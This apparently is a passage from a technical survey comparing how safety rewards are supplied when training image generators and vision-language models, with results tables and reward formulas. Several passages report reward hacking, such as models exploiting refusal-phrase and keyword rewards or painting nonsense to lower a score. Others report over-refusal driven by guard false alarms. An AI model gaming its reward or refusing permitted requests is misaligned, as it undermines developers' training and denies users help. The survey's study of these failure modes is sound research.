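The repainting model did not learn from scores on its own new pictures, as in the other runs. It trained on stored images labelled safe or unsafe. For each one, the software compared how well the model and a frozen copy reconstructed a masked region:

$$r = (\text{copy's error} - \text{model's error}) - b$$

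Training raises *r* for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones. The researchers keep *b*, a running average, between −0.03 and 0.03 so that the dividing line between good and bad reconstructions can't drift far.

For an unsafe image, the model can lower *r* by painting clothes over a naked body or by painting nonsense, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the two. However, the objective has little further effect once *r* is below about −0.1, which limits the incentive to degrade the region more. An earlier stage of training on safe replacements also gives the model examples of good repairs.

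A single classifier determines when a picture is repaired and scores the repairs for safety, quality and faithfulness, so its mistakes affect every stage. On held-out images it correctly labelled 97% of safe images and 89% of violent ones, but only 78% of those showing nudity.

### Which classifier judged each result

The share of images rated unsafe depends heavily on the judge. This table shows results from each paper's main I2P test, separating judges used in computing the reward from those that were not.

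| Run | Judge involved in the reward | Judge outside the reward |
|---|---|---|
| *ShieldDiff* | NudeNet: no nudity found in 97.8% of images | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Q16 combined with NudeNet: 49% to 24% | Multi-Headed Safety Classifier: 25% to 13% |
| Han and Lee, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | NudeNet and OpenAI's service: 41% to 21% | Q16: 43% to 20% |
| Kumar and colleagues | None | Q16: 48.9% to 18.07% |

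The outside judges' results confirm that the rewriter and the controller did more than exploit the classifiers used to train them. These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the test prompts and generators differ. The rate also depends on the judge. For the same pictures from the unprotected generator, Wu and colleagues got 49% with one judge and 25% with the other.

Their results also show that a training classifier can overstate progress once a system is already fairly safe. Adding the rewriter to the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers the generator away from unsafe concepts, cut inappropriate images from 18% to 11% as measured by Q16 and NudeNet, but only from 13% to 12% as measured by the outside classifier. For prompts about illegal activity, the rate fell from 12% to 7% according to Q16 and NudeNet but rose from 8% to 11% according to the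 outside classifier.

Q16 served as an outside check on the training runs, but it is only partly independent of them because both Q16 and the reward model that Kumar and colleagues used are built on CLIP. An image that CLIP represents as safer than it is could therefore earn a high reward and also pass Q16. NudeNet instead locates body parts, and the large drop in its detections supports their result for nudity. For violence, hate and the other harms, their evidence comes from Q16 alone.

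## What supplies the safety reward when vision-language models are trained?

In the main published runs, researchers trained their own classifiers and scoring models to supply the safety reward, or compared the VLM's output with stored labels, instead of using an off-the-shelf guard. No published VLM run appears to take its reward from Llama Guard 3 Vision or its successor, Llama Guard 4.

### A classifier that works like a guard

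The closest case is *COSMO-RL* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open VLM with 72 billion parameters, to produce CoSMo-R1. Part of the reward came from a safety classifier that the team had fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter version of the same VLM. The classifier was trained on data covering 10 areas of risk with 400 subcategories, and it labels an answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unnecessary refusal". An ordinary guard lacks the third label, so it would label a needless refusal safe.

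The reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{visual}} + w_2 R_{\text{helpful}} + w_3 R_{\text{format}} + w_4 R_{\text{task}}$$

The visual part rewards answers that mention the key elements of the image. The helpful part scores usefulness and awareness of risk, and the original 72B model judges both. A simple pattern check determines the format part. On safety questions, the classifier supplies the task part, which rewards safe answers and penalises unsafe ones. Ding and colleagues kept the weights on comparable scales so that no part would dominate.

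Training began with supervised examples. Reinforcement learning then improved general skills, and a final stage trained safety, values and general skills together. Ding and colleagues left safety until the end because later training on complex tasks can make a model lose the safe behavior it has learned.

| Test | Original model | CoSMo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench: harmful requests with images | 70.4% | 90.9% |
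| SIUO: harmless image and text that are risky together | 38.2% | 79.6% |
| MSSBench: requests in safe and unsafe situations | 53.8% | 70.9% |
| XSTest: harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2% | 99.2% |
| IF-Eval: following instructions | 86.3% | 74.9% |

Higher scores are better in every row. The model became safer without refusing more of the XSTest questions, and its average on five reasoning and knowledge tests rose from 61.2% to 68.9%. Its IF-Eval score fell by 11 points, a large drop that the paper describes as insignificant. The comparison also can't isolate the classifier's contribution, because the original model also lacked the supervised safety training.

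Ding and colleagues removed parts of the reward to find out what each one did. The table shows the share of MSSBench situations that the model trained with each version of the reward handled correctly.

| Reward | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 86.5% | 55.3% | 70.9% |
| No helpful part | 94.2% | 44.0% | 69.1% |
| No visual part | 89.2% | 38.5% | 63.8% |
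| Neither | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.4% |

The last version is the nearest published test of a VLM trained mainly on a guard-like verdict, since only the format and task parts remain alongside that verdict. It handled unsafe situations best but failed on 30% of the safe ones, even though the classifier has a label for unnecessary refusals. Its average is almost the same as the full version's. Adding the other two parts therefore made the model more willing to answer but hardly better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones.

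These results warrant caution. Removing either part alone made the model more permissive, but removing both made it more cautious, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also describes the version without the visual part as too cautious, although that version was more permissive in the reported results. Some of the differences may come from chance variation between runs.

### A cost model and a limit on harm

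*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Both learned from BeaverTails-V, the set of questions about images mentioned earlier, which has about 32,000 prompts with two answers each. Each pair has one label for the more helpful answer and another for the safer one. The paper calls these labels human feedback, but it justifies its labelling with evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators, so GPT-4o probably supplied many of them.

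The safety scale runs from −3 to 3. A bare refusal gets 0 or 1, while an answer that also explains the danger and gives guidance gets 2 or 3. An ordinary guard would label both answers safe and give them the same reward.

The reward model *R* learns to score the more helpful answer in each pair higher. The cost model *C* learns to score the more harmful answer higher, and a second part of its training pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. The VLM's goal is then to maximise helpfulness while keeping cost at or below zero. Software turns this into a single objective with an adjustable penalty, λ:

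$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the VLM's weights, and *J* with a subscript is the average reward or cost of its answers. After each step, the software updates the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\lambda + \alpha (J_C - b),\; 0,\; \nu_{\max}\right)$$

The penalty λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit *b* and falls when the cost is below it, and α sets how fast λ changes. In the run that Ji and colleagues plot, λ quickly rose to its maximum, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, then oscillated and finally fell to zero. They capped λ at ν because the VLM could collapse without a cap.

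A limit on the average cost doesn't guarantee that every answer is harmless. If *b* is zero, one answer with a cost of +3 and three with a cost of −1 each meet the limit exactly.

GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the trained version won between 60.5% and 78.0% of the safety comparisons on five tests, and between 57.8% and 87.3% of the helpfulness comparisons. An unchanged model would win 50%. The gains of about 34% in the abstract appear to mean that win rates of about 67% are 34% higher than this baseline, not that harmful answers fell by 34 percentage points.

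Balancing safety and helpfulness lowered safety scores substantially on some tests. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 95.7% of the safety comparisons after training on the safety preferences alone, but only 57.9% after training with the constraint. The constrained version won 77.0% of the helpfulness comparisons. Win rates don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### Why the cost model is not Beaver-Guard-V

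The same project includes a guard, Beaver-Guard-V, trained on the same dataset. It labels a question and answer as safe or as a minor, moderate or severe violation. Ji and colleagues use it to filter out unsafe answers, which the VLM then regenerates. Five rounds of this improved the VLMs' safety by an average of 40.9%, but the guard's labels weren't used to train the models.

The cost model is in effect a second guard that outputs a number. After training on 30,000 preference pairs, it placed answers on the correct side of zero 89.7% of the time. But it also learned from direct comparisons between answers to the same prompt, the judgement reinforcement learning requires, and it ordered 80.4% of pairs correctly.

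The cost model needed more training data than the helpfulness model. With 5,000 pairs, it ordered 54.5% correctly, barely better than guessing, while the helpfulness model reached 82.2%. With 15,000 pairs, the cost model reached 79.3%, and more data added little.

Ji and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on BeaverTails-V. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | J |
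|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 84% | 71% | 0.13 |
| Beaver-Guard-V, two labels | 93% | 47% | 0.46 |
| Beaver-Guard-V, four labels | 87% | 20% | 0.67 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision had a *J* of 0.90 on responses in Meta's test. In this test its accuracy was 64%, while a guard that flagged everything would have scored about 63%, judging by the published precision and recall. Differences between Meta's rules and those of BeaverTails-V probably explain part of the gap, and Beaver-Guard-V had the advantage of being trained on the same dataset. But a developer training a VLM to follow the BeaverTails-V rules would get a very weak reward signal from Meta's guard.

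### Stored tags instead of a judge

Rong and colleagues avoid running a judge model during training. As described earlier, software instead compares the VLM's safety tags and behaviour with stored labels, which come from a dataset called SafeTag-VL-3K. The reward is

$$R = F \times (0.5\,T + 0.5\,B)$$

*F* is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. *B* is 1 if the VLM refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. *T* is 0.5 for the correct combined tag, plus 0.25 each for the correct image and text tags. If the combined tag is wrong, both *T* and *B* are 0.

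A vision-language model that tags a harmless request correctly and answers it receives a reward of 1. If it gives the same tags but refuses, it receives 0.5. If it calls the request unsafe and refuses, it receives 0. Refusing everything is therefore a poor strategy if the training data contains enough harmless requests.

The researchers trained the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reason before answering, with eight rollouts per prompt. The first two results columns show average safety scores from GPT-4o-mini, rescaled to a 100-point scale. The jailbreak column averages three tests, including one that hides harmful requests in pictures of text.

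| Model | Jailbreaks | SIUO | Refusals on MOSSBench | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 90.6 | 89.9 | 27.0% | 76.3 |
| 4B, SafeGRPO | 99.2 | 93.9 | 24.3% | 78.1 |
| 4B, supervised on VLGuard | 96.9 | 90.4 | 98.3% | 16.6 |
| 8B, before training | 89.3 | 86.5 | 21.0% | 78.0 |
| 8B, SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 94.3 | 20.0% | 78.8 |

The refusal percentages suggest a test of 300 requests, which would mean that after training the 4B model refused eight fewer requests and the 8B model three fewer. Differences that small could be chance, but there is no sign of the over-refusal that supervised training on the VLGuard dataset caused. Rong and colleagues attribute part of the supervised model's drop on general tests to answers that no longer followed the required format, so its low score exaggerates its loss of ability.

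The list of refusal words is a weakness because it includes "unsafe" and "not allowed", which also appear in good advice. If a user uploads a photo of a ladder and asks how to set it up, an answer warning that a soft surface is unsafe could count as a refusal. The VLM would then lose half its reward because it gave a useful warning.

Yao and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem. Their reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With GRPO, an outside judge classed 48% to 53% of the answers as reward exploitation, depending on model size. With RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, the figure was 67% to 68%.

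The researchers attribute GRPO's better result to its normalisation. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences, as the earlier examples showed, but also shrinks the effect of an extreme reward. If one answer in a group of eight contains the phrase, its advantage is about 2.65 under GRPO but 6 under RLOO.

Rewards based on stored reference answers gave better results than rewards for refusing. With a 32B model, Yao and colleagues found exploitation in 11.9% of answers when the model was rewarded for matching keywords from a reference answer. Average quality improved, but 26.4% of the answers were worse than the starting model's.

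They also compared two ways to check whether an answer used the image. The keyword check described earlier slightly increased exploitation on safety questions. On questions about charts, using a large VLM as a judge reduced exploitation from 10.0% to 8.5%. A judge model may be worth the extra compute, although the two checks were used on different tasks.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

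A VLM can reach a safe answer through reasoning that contains dangerous details or ignores the image. *SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a reward model, GRM-7B, to grade both the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 10. The criteria include logic, factual accuracy, use of the image and awareness of risk. A claim about something that isn't in the image caps both grades at 4.

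The total reward is

$$R = r + a + \lambda_f f$$

where *r* and *a* are the grades for reasoning and answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *f* is a format score and λ with the subscript *f* is its weight.

Before adding up the scores, GRM-7B decides whether the output is safe. If the output is unsafe, or its reasoning scores 3 or less, the VLM must explain what was wrong and write a corrected answer, which is then graded. Under the published formulas, training changes the probability of the explanation and correction but does not directly lower the probability of the unsafe first attempt. A rollout that is safe from the start earns the same reward as one that becomes equally good after correction, so the reward alone doesn't favour getting the answer right the first time.

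Before training, Yi and colleagues collected three answers from each of seven VLMs for each of about 159,000 examples, about 3.3 million answers in total, and graded them with the reward model. For training, they kept about 10,000 examples with moderate average grades and large differences between answers. This selection should also reduce the number of uniform groups.

Qwen2.5-VL was trained with five rollouts per prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded its outputs on six tests, and an output counted as safe only if it received the top safety grade.

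| Version of the model | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| 3B, answer grade only | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| 3B, reasoning grade only | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| 3B, both grades | 63.8% | 75.2% |
| 3B, both grades and corrections | 70.2% | 79.0% |
| 7B, before training | 49.3% | 73.3% |
| 7B, full method | 81.9% | 84.5% |

Grading the answer alone produced about two-thirds of the 3B model's total gain in safety. Adding the reasoning grade raised safety by five points, and adding corrections raised it by another six. This suggests that guards that read only the final answer may provide a useful reward, although GRM-7B's grade contains far more information than a safe-or-unsafe label.

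A specialised reward model also did better than a much larger general one. On VLGuard, a 3B model trained with a 7B version of GRM was safe in 82.0% of cases and helpful in 88.3%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the reward model, the figures were 76.7% and 87.1%.

The reward model's instructions mattered even more. With a simpler scoring prompt, training reduced the share of BeaverTails-V on which the 3B model was helpful from 58.4% to 25.9%. With weighted criteria, training raised it to 85.3%. Poor instructions can therefore cause even a capable reward model to make a VLM worse than it was before training.

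### Three ways to combine harmlessness with helpfulness

In the earlier example of the locked bicycle photo, one answer might suggest a locksmith and proof of ownership, a second might refuse, and a third might explain how to cut the lock unnoticed. A scorer that ignores safety might give these answers helpfulness scores, *h*, of 0.8, 0.1 and 1.0. A perfect guard would label the first two safe (*s* = 1) and the third unsafe (*s* = 0).

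| Method | Helpful and safe | Refusal | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *h* + 0.5*s* | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum, *h* + 2*s* | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Gate, *h* × *s* | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Constraint, *h* − λ(1 − *s*), λ = 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Constraint, λ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Constraint, λ = 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

When the reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety scores, which answer earns more depends on the safety weight. At a weight of 0.5, helping a thief earns more than refusing. Refusing earns more once the weight exceeds 0.9, the difference between the two answers' helpfulness scores. If another unsafe answer were even more helpful, the weight would have to be larger for refusing to outrank it.

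A gate rewards helpfulness only if the output is safe and gives every unsafe answer zero, so the developer doesn't have to choose a weight between safety and helpfulness. But if every answer in a group is unsafe, the VLM learns nothing from that group. SaFeR-VLM deals with this by asking for corrections. SafeGRPO applies its gate to the format and the combined tag instead of the content of the answer.

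At any moment, a constraint is equivalent to a weighted sum. With λ at 0.5, the differences between the three rewards are the same as in the first row, so GRPO would calculate the same advantages of +1.16, −1.28 and +0.12. But λ changes during training. If unsafe answers exceed the limit, λ rises until they no longer earn more reward than safe ones. If unsafe answers become rare, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

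Ji and colleagues compared a fixed penalty with an adjustable one on Qwen2-VL-7B. The results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on the size of the penalty, and extreme values led to gibberish. With an adjustable penalty, the win rates for safety and helpfulness were both about 70% whatever the starting value. This is good evidence for adjusting the penalty when a developer doesn't know the right weight in advance, but the developer still has to set the limit on harm, the speed of adjustment and the maximum penalty.

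The effect of a guard's mistake depends on the method. If the guard wrongly flags the locksmith answer, a gate cuts that answer's reward from 0.8 to 0, below the refusal's 0.1. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.5 cuts it from 1.3 to 0.8, still above the refusal's 0.6. A low weight protects useful answers from false alarms but reduces the penalty for harmful ones.

The two tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision show how much this could matter for a gate. Suppose the guard never flags the refusal but makes random mistakes on the other two answers. With the error rates from Meta's test, the average rewards would be 0.79 for the safe answer, 0.10 for the refusal and 0.08 for the unsafe answer. With the error rates from BeaverTails-V, the safe answer would average 0.23, the refusal 0.10 and the unsafe answer 0.16, so helping the thief would get a higher average reward than refusing.

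Constraints are especially sensitive to false alarms because they depend on the measured level of harm as well as on differences within a group. Suppose a developer allows at most 5% of answers to be flagged. With the error rates from Meta's test, the guard would flag 5% when about 3.8% of answers were truly unsafe. With a false positive rate of 71%, the VLM could give only safe answers and still exceed the limit, unless it started refusing. The penalty would rise to its maximum, and refusing would be the easiest way to lower the measured harm. The developer would need to correct the scorer's average error, as Han did.

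### Why researchers built their own signals

Most of the researchers' stated reasons concern what they wanted the VLM to learn. Ji and colleagues wanted separate labels for helpfulness and safety, because a single preference mixes the two. They also wanted questions in which the image matters. On SPA-VL, an existing safety dataset, 4.0% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers were unsafe without the image and 10.8% with it. On BeaverTails-V, the figures were 3.6% and 27.6%.

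Yi and colleagues argue that most defences act on the final output and leave the reasoning unchecked. Llama Guard 3 Vision could process the reasoning if a developer included it in the assistant's message, but Meta built it to classify a message as a whole. It wouldn't grade the reasoning and the answer separately, and its output wouldn't show that the reasoning had ignored a warning label in the photo.

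Rong and colleagues favor rules mainly for their consistency and scale. They argue that using people or language models to judge open-ended answers limits both. They also replaced the original labels in their source datasets because the datasets defined safety differently. An off-the-shelf guard would have the same problem, since its safety rules may differ from the developer's. Their method still depends on a judge model, since GPT-5 wrote the labels, but only once for each example.

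Ding and colleagues wanted to train safety and general ability together, because adding safety training afterwards can damage reasoning or cause needless refusals. Their classifier's third label suits that aim.

Compute requirements also affect the choice. Yao and colleagues kept their strongest judge, a 235B-parameter VLM, out of the safety reward because they wanted to study rewards that need little compute, which they expect real training systems to use. Yi and colleagues used two of their eight GPUs just to run the 7B reward model.

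None of these researchers reports training a VLM with an off-the-shelf guard as the reward, so their reasons aren't evidence that a guard would fail in that role. A guard would also save much of the work described above because it needs no new preference pairs or safety tags, although a developer would still need a labelled sample to check its accuracy. Llama Guard 3 Vision has 11 billion parameters, more than GRM-7B, but it would produce only a few tokens per answer instead of a written assessment.

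Another advantage is that a developer can read Meta's hazard list before training and decide whether it suits the product. The dataset behind the cost model in *Safe RLHF-V* also has a list of 20 detailed harm categories, but the model outputs only a number, which doesn't indicate which category an answer falls into. Llama Guard 3 Vision gives a category code, though the tests described earlier suggest that its codes can be unreliable.

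A guard could also check the content of answers, which SafeGRPO's reward ignores. A developer could keep the stored labels and give an answer the behaviour reward only if a guard also rates it safe. With eight rollouts for each of 3,000 examples, one pass through the data would need at most 24,000 verdicts. Needless refusals would still lose half the reward or more, because the stored labels would identify them. But the guard's false alarms could reduce the reward for useful answers.
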